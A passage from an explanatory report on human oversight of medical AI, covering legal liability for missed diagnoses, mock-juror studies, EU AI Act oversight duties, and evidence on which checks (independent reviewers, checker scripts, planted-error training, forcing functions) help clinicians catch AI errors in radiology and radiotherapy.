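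According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT thinks a developer is more likely to be liable when its system can do more without human input. On that view, replacing software that advises a radiologist with software that reports on images without one would shift much of the legal risk from the radiologist to the developer.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a separate EU law, sets duties for manufacturers and hospitals but doesn't give injured patients a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a companion directive on AI liability but withdrew it in October 2025.

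Article 14 requires manufacturers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias and requires manufacturers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in the Pakistani trial who were trained to evaluate AI critically still did much worse when its advice was flawed.

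Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk AI. A hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't explicitly require giving them time for this, although "support" could reasonably include it.

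Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medical images.

Hospitals and manufacturers don't have to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI yet. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Medical devices are generally in the second group, so the new product liability rules will start to apply more than a year and a half before the oversight duties for most image-reading software.

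Once both laws apply, the woman could argue that the lung software breached Article 14 if it did not show the information a radiologist needed to question its output, and that the court should therefore presume a defect. National law can also assign responsibility more directly. An Italian law passed in September 2025 leaves the final decision to the health professional, who keeps ultimate responsibility for it.

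### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. *Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI might affect those decisions. According to a summary by the AI vendor AZmed, *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

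| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | Not given |

Most of the percentages come from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025). That summary and AZmed's give different lung cancer figures for when the AI also missed the cancer (63.5% in one and 65.2% in the other), but the difference is too small to change the result.

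Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for missing a problem when the AI had found it. They weren't clearly more lenient when the AI had missed it too, unless they learned the AI's error rate. In the woman's case, pointing out that the software also missed the problem would be a weak defence on its own.

The effect might be larger for a whole jury. If 12 people drawn at random voted on the brain bleed case without discussing it, at least seven would side with the patient about 39% of the time when the AI had missed the bleed and about 92% of the time when the AI had found it. Real jurors deliberate and hear from expert witnesses, so this calculation shows only how a moderate difference in individual votes can grow when a majority decides.

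These results give radiologists a legal reason to follow up an AI alert even when they think it is wrong. If a radiologist dismisses the alert and the patient turns out to have cancer, there will be a record that the software was right. If the radiologist orders a scan and it finds nothing, the patient has had some worry and extra radiation but is unlikely to sue. Radiologists get little extra legal reason to search images the software left unmarked, because jurors hardly changed their view when the radiologist and the software missed the same cancer.

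The three ethics councils worry about a similar incentive. They argue that if a highly accurate system gives only a diagnosis, a doctor who disagrees takes on a risk that a doctor who agrees can avoid. They want AI systems to show enough of their reasoning for doctors to challenge it, a condition they call "Human-in-the-Reasoning". That would make it fairer to hold doctors responsible for overlooking an error, if they can use the explanation to find it. The experiments with heat maps and reasoning from language models give reason to doubt that they can.

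The incentive extends beyond American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2020 American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed independent medical experts have great influence. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor followed or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

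| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group gave the doctor a higher average rating when the AI had agreed. Two of the six differences could easily be due to chance: the German doctors' ratings of the standard dose and the German adults' ratings of the unusual one. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the German doctors rated it as highly as a standard one, so AI advice might considerably influence medical experts too.

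Both experiments used short written cases. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their American participants, mostly for failing checks or not finishing. They collected their data in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

Changing how radiologists work may also protect them in court. In a later experiment, described in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a brain scan that a radiologist had interpreted with AI. The results suggest that jurors are more sympathetic to radiologists who read the scan once without AI and again with it. Nobody knows whether this would help when the AI misses the problem, as it did in the woman's case (AJMC, 2026). In the Milan mammography experiment, reading the images before seeing the AI's suggestions made little difference to how often radiologists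 followed wrong ones, so this way of working could protect the radiologist more than the patient.

### Whether a signature only moves the blame

Critics of human oversight argue that a signature can make someone responsible for an error without making the error less likely. Their argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an error only if they could control the outcome and could have known about the error.
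2. People who approve AI output often lack that control or knowledge.
3. Their signature still makes them the obvious people to blame.
4. A signature can therefore move blame away from those who built or chose the system without preventing harm.

The first step, which Sterz and colleagues also take, is about moral blame. English law can be stricter. Courts judge a junior doctor by the standard expected of someone doing that job, so a trainee who did their honest best can still be negligent. Someone who accepts the first step might therefore agree that the trust should compensate the woman but object to a professional regulator punishing the radiologist.

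The second step is most convincing for errors that reviewers can't see, like the wrong number on the request form in the prostate experiment. It is less convincing for the woman's X-ray, because the cancer was on the radiologist's screen. Still, the radiologist may have lacked the time to search for it, or searched less carefully because the software marked nothing.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) supports the third step with accidents in other industries. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a control room light went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, even though the valve had stuck open. The operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, and much of the public blame fell on them. Elish argues that blaming the nearest human operator can protect the reputation of a complex system.

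Doctors' organisations in the UK make a legal version of this argument, in which the clinician becomes a "liability sink" that absorbs claims. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned of this in June 2026, according to WireByte's *AI in Healthcare* (2026). The gap in UK product liability law makes the warning more plausible, because a patient who can't use strict liability against a software company has more reason to look for a mistake by the person who signed.

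For NHS hospital doctors, however, the state-backed scheme normally covers the financial cost. The doctor still faces an investigation and possible referral to the General Medical Council, and has to live with having missed a cancer. A signature doesn't settle who is liable, because a radiologist who reasonably relied on the tool isn't negligent, and the woman may then be left without compensation.

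Green (2022) extends the fourth step in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and, before relying on human oversight, to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm properly.

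His evidence comes from government decisions, and radiologists probably have more relevant expertise than many officials who review an algorithm's output. But a hospital could make the mistake he describes by deciding that a tool that misses too many cancers is acceptable because "a radiologist checks everything". It would be treating the radiologist's signature as evidence of safety without having measured how many of the tool's errors its radiologists catch.

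### What a named person still adds

One reply to this argument is that a named radiologist can refuse to sign. A radiologist can also phone the family doctor to ask why a patient with a clear X-ray is losing weight, which software that drafts a normal report won't do. Even a reviewer who misses half of the errors prevents some harm. This reply fails if the hospital punishes refusals or leaves no time for them, but the remedy then is to give the radiologist real authority, which removing the signature wouldn't do.

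A signature also helps an injured patient find someone to ask. Without a name, the woman might find the hospital blaming the manufacturer and the manufacturer blaming the hospital's settings. But compensation doesn't have to depend on individual fault. The three ethics councils describe a no-fault fund, paid into by AI companies, as one option for harm from complex systems. With such a fund, or if the hospital were liable by default, the woman wouldn't need to prove that the signer was careless, though the signature would still identify someone who could explain what happened.

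Accountability can also give professionals a reason to demand better tools. A radiologist who will have to answer for missed cancers has good reason to ask how many the software misses, and to object if nobody knows. But radiologists often don't choose the software, so the incentive works better if the hospital that buys it also pays for its errors and can recover the cost from the manufacturer, because the hospital can write performance requirements into the contract.

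A fourth reply is that professionals already sign for results from instruments they can't fully inspect. A radiologist doesn't recompute a CT scanner's image, and a doctor who prescribes a drug after a blood test hasn't checked the analyser's chemistry. Few people think their signatures are meaningless. Both the radiologist and the doctor rely on other people to calibrate the equipment, and they answer for how they use the result.

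This comparison is good, but it supports a narrower kind of signature than many hospitals ask for. A laboratory can run a sample with a known value through its analyser every morning to catch many faults before they affect patients. A similar check of AI software can reveal a general decline in performance, but it can't show whether the software missed this woman's cancer. A radiologist who signs to confirm that they read the X-ray themselves can answer for that reading, but if they also vouch for the software, they are signing for something that only the manufacturer and the hospital are in a position to test.

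## What makes a review catch more

A hospital whose reviewers miss too many errors can add another check, hand part of the checking to separate software, train the reviewers or change what they see first. It can also keep some errors out of the plan in the first place. The evidence for some of these remedies is much better than for others.

### More checks, and different ones

Radiotherapy departments have long used several imperfect checks so that one can catch errors another misses. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues estimated how well this could work. They used 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported between 2007 and 2010, none of which had harmed a patient. They judged which of 15 common checks could have revealed the error in each of the 292 incidents that could have been serious and in 30 minor ones picked at random.

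A physicist's review of the plan could have revealed 63% of the incidents, and every other check less than 50%. Seven checks together could have revealed 97%, and adding more made no difference. (The published abstract says seven but lists eight, including the oncologist's review, the therapists' pause before treatment and weekly chart checks.)

These figures are the shares of errors a check could reveal, and staff catch fewer. In the near-miss study by Gopan and colleagues, physicists caught only 38% of the errors they could have caught at their review. At the same rate, a review that could reveal 63% of errors would catch about 24%. The 97% figure is probably also too high, because the clinics' reports left out errors that nobody noticed.

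Extra checks help most when they are independent, so that an error that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose three independent checks catch 63%, 50% and 40% of errors. The share that gets past all three is:

(1 − 0.63) × (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.111

Together they catch 89%.

Reviewers of AI output are less likely to be independent, because they all look at the same plan. Suppose 30% of errors don't show in the plan, such as a wrong safety margin that someone typed into the request form. If the three checks still catch 63%, 50% and 40% of all errors, they must catch 90%, 71% and 57% of the visible ones. Together they catch nearly every visible error but none of the hidden ones, or only 69% of all errors.

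| How the three checks overlap | Errors caught | Errors missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89% | 111 |
| 30% of errors hidden from all three | 69% | 309 |
| Second and third checks catch only what the first also catches | 63% | 370 |

The same problem affects image readings. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, points out that a referee who settles disagreements can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. If the reader and the AI make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to settle.

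A second review by the same kind of specialist may therefore add little. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes work by Siebert and colleagues in which a second physics check found no errors. The first physicists may have caught everything, but the result would be the same if both reviews missed the same errors.

People in a different role can find errors that physicists overlook. *Failure mode and effects analysis for errors detected during pretreatment physics plan* reports on 1,406 plans from a department in Taiwan in 2019. Physicists found 201 errors, and radiation therapists who checked the plans afterwards found another 140. The physicists therefore caught about 59% of the errors found, though some of the later ones may have arisen after their review. About 44% of the errors the therapists found involved the reference images for positioning the patient, which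 therapists need for their own work.

A hospital that can afford one more reviewer would probably gain most by giving that person different information, such as the request form and the written instructions. Each extra check takes staff time on every plan, including the great majority that have no serious errors.

### Software that checks the software

A separate program can compare hundreds of settings without getting tired. Semeniuk and Wroe say such tools verify these settings in seconds, so physicists can concentrate on items that need more skill. They also warn that many of the tools read directly from the clinic's live patient database, which could slow the database or damage its data during working hours.

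A radiotherapy department in Maastricht wrote a script to check treatment plans and presented its results at the 2026 congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society. *Implementing an Automated Plan Check in a High-Volume Radiotherapy Department* (Schouenberg, van Elmpt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the script detected errors in 33% of 1,228 plans over 28 weeks, and that staff corrected them before approving the plans. In a survey, 28 therapists estimated that the script saved them an average of 27% of their checking time. The report does not break down the errors by severity or count those the script missed.

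Getting about 100 therapists to use the script properly was harder. At first they used it for only 37% of plans. Use rose above 90% once the department built the script into the normal workflow and removed the manual checks that duplicated it. This change made the work faster but also removed an independent check on the script. Only half of the therapists completed the compulsory online training. Some then began running the script on types of treatment it wasn't approved for, up to ten times a week, without knowing the risks. Targeted training stopped this.

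A physicist who signs a plan after such a check relies on the script author's work but can't inspect the code for every patient. It would be sensible for another named person to sign for the script, stating the version in use, the items it checks and the treatments it covers. The physicist would then sign for everything else.

Whoever signs for the script would need evidence that it works. *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for total marrow lymphoid irradiation* describes how an existing checking program was adapted to automated plans and tested for false alarms and missed errors before it was used on patients. *Automatic quality assurance of radiotherapy treatment plans using Bayesian networks* used test plans with errors planted in 5% of them, because the clinics' incident reports contained too few real errors. A clinic could repeat this kind of seeded-error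 study, with software as the reviewer, after every update.

The checker must also get its information from a different source than the planning software does. If both read the prostate margin from the same request form and the form is wrong, the checker will confirm the error. A physicist may take a screen with no warnings as proof that the plan is safe, which is automation bias again.

Another automatic check measures the dose during treatment. *In-vivo dosimetry using electronic portal imaging in online-adaptive radiotherapy for rectal cancer* defines in vivo dosimetry as confirming the dose by measurement in or on the patient. In one common method, an imaging panel on the treatment machine records the beam after it passes through the body, and software compares the result with the plan.

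Ford, Terezakis and colleagues analysed 250 near misses in an earlier paper, *A Quantification of the Effectiveness of Standard QA Measures at Preventing Errors* (2011). They judged that this method could have detected 83% of the near misses, and X-ray images taken with the treatment beam 53%. The usual test of a complex plan on a measuring device before treatment could have detected almost none. These figures are again judgements about what a check could reveal. Elekta, which makes radiotherapy machines, helped to fund the research.

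Measuring the dose works well for catching delivery errors, but it can miss errors in the plan because it only compares the dose with that plan. If the machine accurately delivers a plan with a 3 mm margin where the instructions required 6 mm, there will be no alert. The check also comes after treatment has started, so staff who find an error after the first of 20 equal sessions have already delivered 5% of the dose.

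Someone also has to interpret the alerts. According to *Detection of the failed-tolerance causes of electronic-portal-imaging-device-based in vivo dosimetry*, clinics may use a difference of 5% as the limit, and the machine, the plan, the delivery or a change in the patient's anatomy can cause a reading outside it. Haughey, Biggar and colleagues (2026), in *Results of an international survey of SunCHECK Patient users*, say that limited guidance is still a barrier to routine use.

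### Practising on planted errors

A physicist may review many plans before seeing a serious error, and so gets little practice at recognising one. In *AAPM WGPE report 394*, Johnson, Schubert and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend simulated error training, in which physicists review mock plans that contain hazardous errors, find out which ones they missed and learn what those errors look like.

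Some of the same specialists had tried this at an online workshop in 2021 (Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, 2022, *Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop*). More than 100 people had 20 minutes to review each of two cases. In one, the patient had an undocumented pacemaker, and in the other, the target on the spine was wrong. Detection rates ranged from 21% to 92%, depending on the error. Participants were only slightly better at finding the more dangerous errors.

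Of the 53 people who gave feedback, 96% considered the cases an effective training tool. But the organisers didn't test participants before and after the workshop, so the feedback doesn't show that they got better at detecting errors. Training could still help with errors that reviewers can see but don't recognise, though not with errors they could catch only from a number that isn't on their screen. Because trainees see too few examples of flawed plans, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues developed ways to generate ones that look realistic to experienced clinicians, described in *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*.

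A hospital could also plant errors in routine work to measure how many its reviewers catch. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this in a study by adding mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work. Using planted errors routinely to monitor people who approve AI output is still only a proposal here. It might also keep reviewers more alert, since people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

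The main drawback of testing reviewers with planted errors is the number of cases needed. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 78%. If each review took half an hour, 100 planted cases would take 50 hours of specialists' time. The hospital would also need a reliable way to stop a planted error from reaching a patient when a reviewer approves it.

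### Reading before looking at the AI

A radiologist who reads an X-ray before seeing the software's output searches the whole image without being influenced by it, and can then use the output to correct that reading. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which junior specialists made their own diagnosis before reviewing the AI's suggestions.

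Randomised evidence doesn't clearly favour having doctors read a case before they see the AI's opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. Better average accuracy doesn't mean that doctors caught more of the AI's mistakes. When researchers in Milan planted wrong categories, radiologists who had read the mammogram first followed them almost as often as those who hadn't.

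One reason may be that people abandon their first reading without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed their mammogram readings with AI and explained any changes. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, but in other cases they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

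Hospitals may also find this order hard to enforce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German breast-screening study, the AI's "normal" label was already visible in the worklist. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which means they knew part of the AI's answer before they opened an image.

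The order matters for the AI too. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns in its title that a doctor who gives a language model their own assessment first can influence its answer. If the doctor is wrong and the model agrees, the doctor may mistake that agreement for a second opinion. A doctor who wants an independent answer should write down a diagnosis but keep it out of the chat.

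The extra time depends on the task. Reading a mammogram before seeing the AI's result adds little if the radiologist has to read it anyway. Drawing contours before seeing the AI's version could cancel out all the time the software saves. For head and neck organs, the median times in one study suggest that drawing by hand and then correcting the AI's version could take 72 minutes, 17 more than drawing by hand alone. An oncologist could instead draw the target by hand on a few slices before opening the AI's draft. That would take much less time, but researchers would still need to test it.

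### Stopping errors before the review

Reviewers almost never catch an error that leaves no trace in what they see, so a hospital can protect patients from it only by making it less common. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* lists simplification, standardisation, automation and forcing functions among the most effective ways to reduce hazards. A forcing function is a feature that prevents someone from continuing until they have completed a required step.

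The department in Taiwan used several of these. Staff had been copying information into paper charts by hand, and in 2019 physicists found 40 cases in which staff had recorded the wrong shift for positioning the patient. The department replaced the paper charts with electronic ones, and added checkpoints that planners had to complete before continuing and a script to correct for the treatment couch.

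| Error | 2019 (1,406 plans) | 2020 (1,311 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong handwritten shift | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong correction for the couch | 15 | 7 |
| Missing or wrong link between beam and image | 27 | 19 |
| Image-transfer and data-entry errors that therapists found after the physicists' review | 119 | 84 |

These are real errors in routine work, so the result is more useful than a survey. But it comes from one department, with no comparison group. The electronic charts came into use only in May 2020, so if the count covers the whole year, they can't be the only reason the wrong shifts disappeared.

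Software can also stop when it gets bad data. *An institutional experience of a scripting‐driven automation* describes a planning script for emergency palliative treatment that stops if the prescription is missing or the machine doesn't support the chosen beam energy. A check like this wouldn't have caught the wrong prostate margin, because 3 mm is a possible value.

A safe default would suit that error better. The form could fill in the 4 mm and 6 mm from the clinic's written instructions and ask anyone who changed them to give a reason, which the physicist would see later. Nobody in the prostate experiment tested this. A mistake in the default would affect every plan, and a busy oncologist might leave the default in place for a patient who needs different values.

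A hospital can adjust the score at which image-reading software marks a scan. Lowering this threshold would leave fewer unmarked cancers, which radiologists are much worse at finding. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of 10,000 mammograms, including 54 of the 60 with cancer. If a lower threshold doubled the number of marked mammograms and included three more of the cancers, radiologists would have three unmarked cancers to find instead of six, but 1,943 false alarms to dismiss instead of 946.

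The best threshold may depend on who reads the images. The study of eye photographs suggests pairing very sensitive AI with readers who rarely call an image abnormal, and using a stricter threshold where false alarms are a bigger concern. The researchers didn't test thresholds chosen for particular readers, so this is also a proposal.

### Time and workload

Doctors at chart rounds caught far fewer planted errors towards the end of the meeting, which suggests that tired or rushed reviewers miss more. Physicists in the Taiwanese department review one plan at a time and no more than two in a row, because in their experience doing more makes them less likely to find errors. They haven't published a comparison showing how much this helps.

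Even a short, careful check can be a burden. *Enhancing patient safety in radiotherapy* reports on a 16-item electronic checklist that radiation therapists completed for 98% of new treatments. Of the seven who answered a questionnaire, most needed five to ten minutes per checklist, and two considered the workload excessive. At ten minutes each, checklists for 30 new patients a week would take five hours. A second therapist also reviewed and signed most of the checklists.

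### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

A reviewer can catch what the AI misses only by finding it without the AI's help. If reviewers lose that ability after months of working with AI, sign-off will gradually catch fewer errors.

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

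The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

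This doesn't prove that the endoscopists lost skill. Colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled to 1,382 in the second period because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The fall was also largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, and an unusually high rate tends to drop by itself.

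Endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Loss of skill alone wouldn't easily explain that, since the AI was supposed to help them. The adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with something else having changed at the centres. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that many trials may overstate the benefit of AI because their comparison groups include doctors whose unaided performance has already declined.

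In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors practise it less and use their attention elsewhere, and that this is dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They propose that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

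Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss, and a larger study has since failed to confirm the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

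| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. But for the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large a drop as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested people after the AI was removed, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might be temporary, or it might be a habit of relying on the AI that ends when it is removed.

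Neither study covers contours, treatment plans or X-rays, so it is still unknown whether people who approve those lose skill. The Royal College of Radiologists' advice to keep drawing some contours by hand is therefore a precaution. Doing so takes fairly little effort and gives a department a record of how its staff perform without the software.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The most convincing way to test a remedy is to plant errors in AI output and compare reviewers who use the remedy with reviewers who don't. Tests close to this have had promising results for checklists and disappointing results for reading the case before seeing the AI output. The evidence for most other remedies is less direct. The table ranks the remedies from strongest evidence to weakest.

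| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software that compares settings | Found errors in a third of 1,228 routine plans | Someone must test and maintain it, and its missed errors are uncounted |
| Preventing errors at entry | Several common errors fell in one department | A wrong default affects every plan |
| Another reviewer with a different role | Therapists found 140 errors after physicists' review | Staff time on every plan |
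| Measuring dose during treatment | Could have revealed 83% of near misses, in experts' judgement | Can't reveal a wrong target, and treatment has already begun |
| Reading before seeing the AI | Little difference when researchers planted errors | Can cancel the time saved on contours |
| Training with simulated errors | Participants' approval | No measured improvement in detection |
| Planted errors in routine work, practice without AI, thresholds matched to readers | Proposals only | Staff time or more false alarms |

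Protected time is hard to rank because none of these studies measured whether reviewers of AI output catch more errors when given more time. Most of the other remedies need protected time anyway, because a second reviewer, a dose alert or a lower threshold adds to the work of checking.
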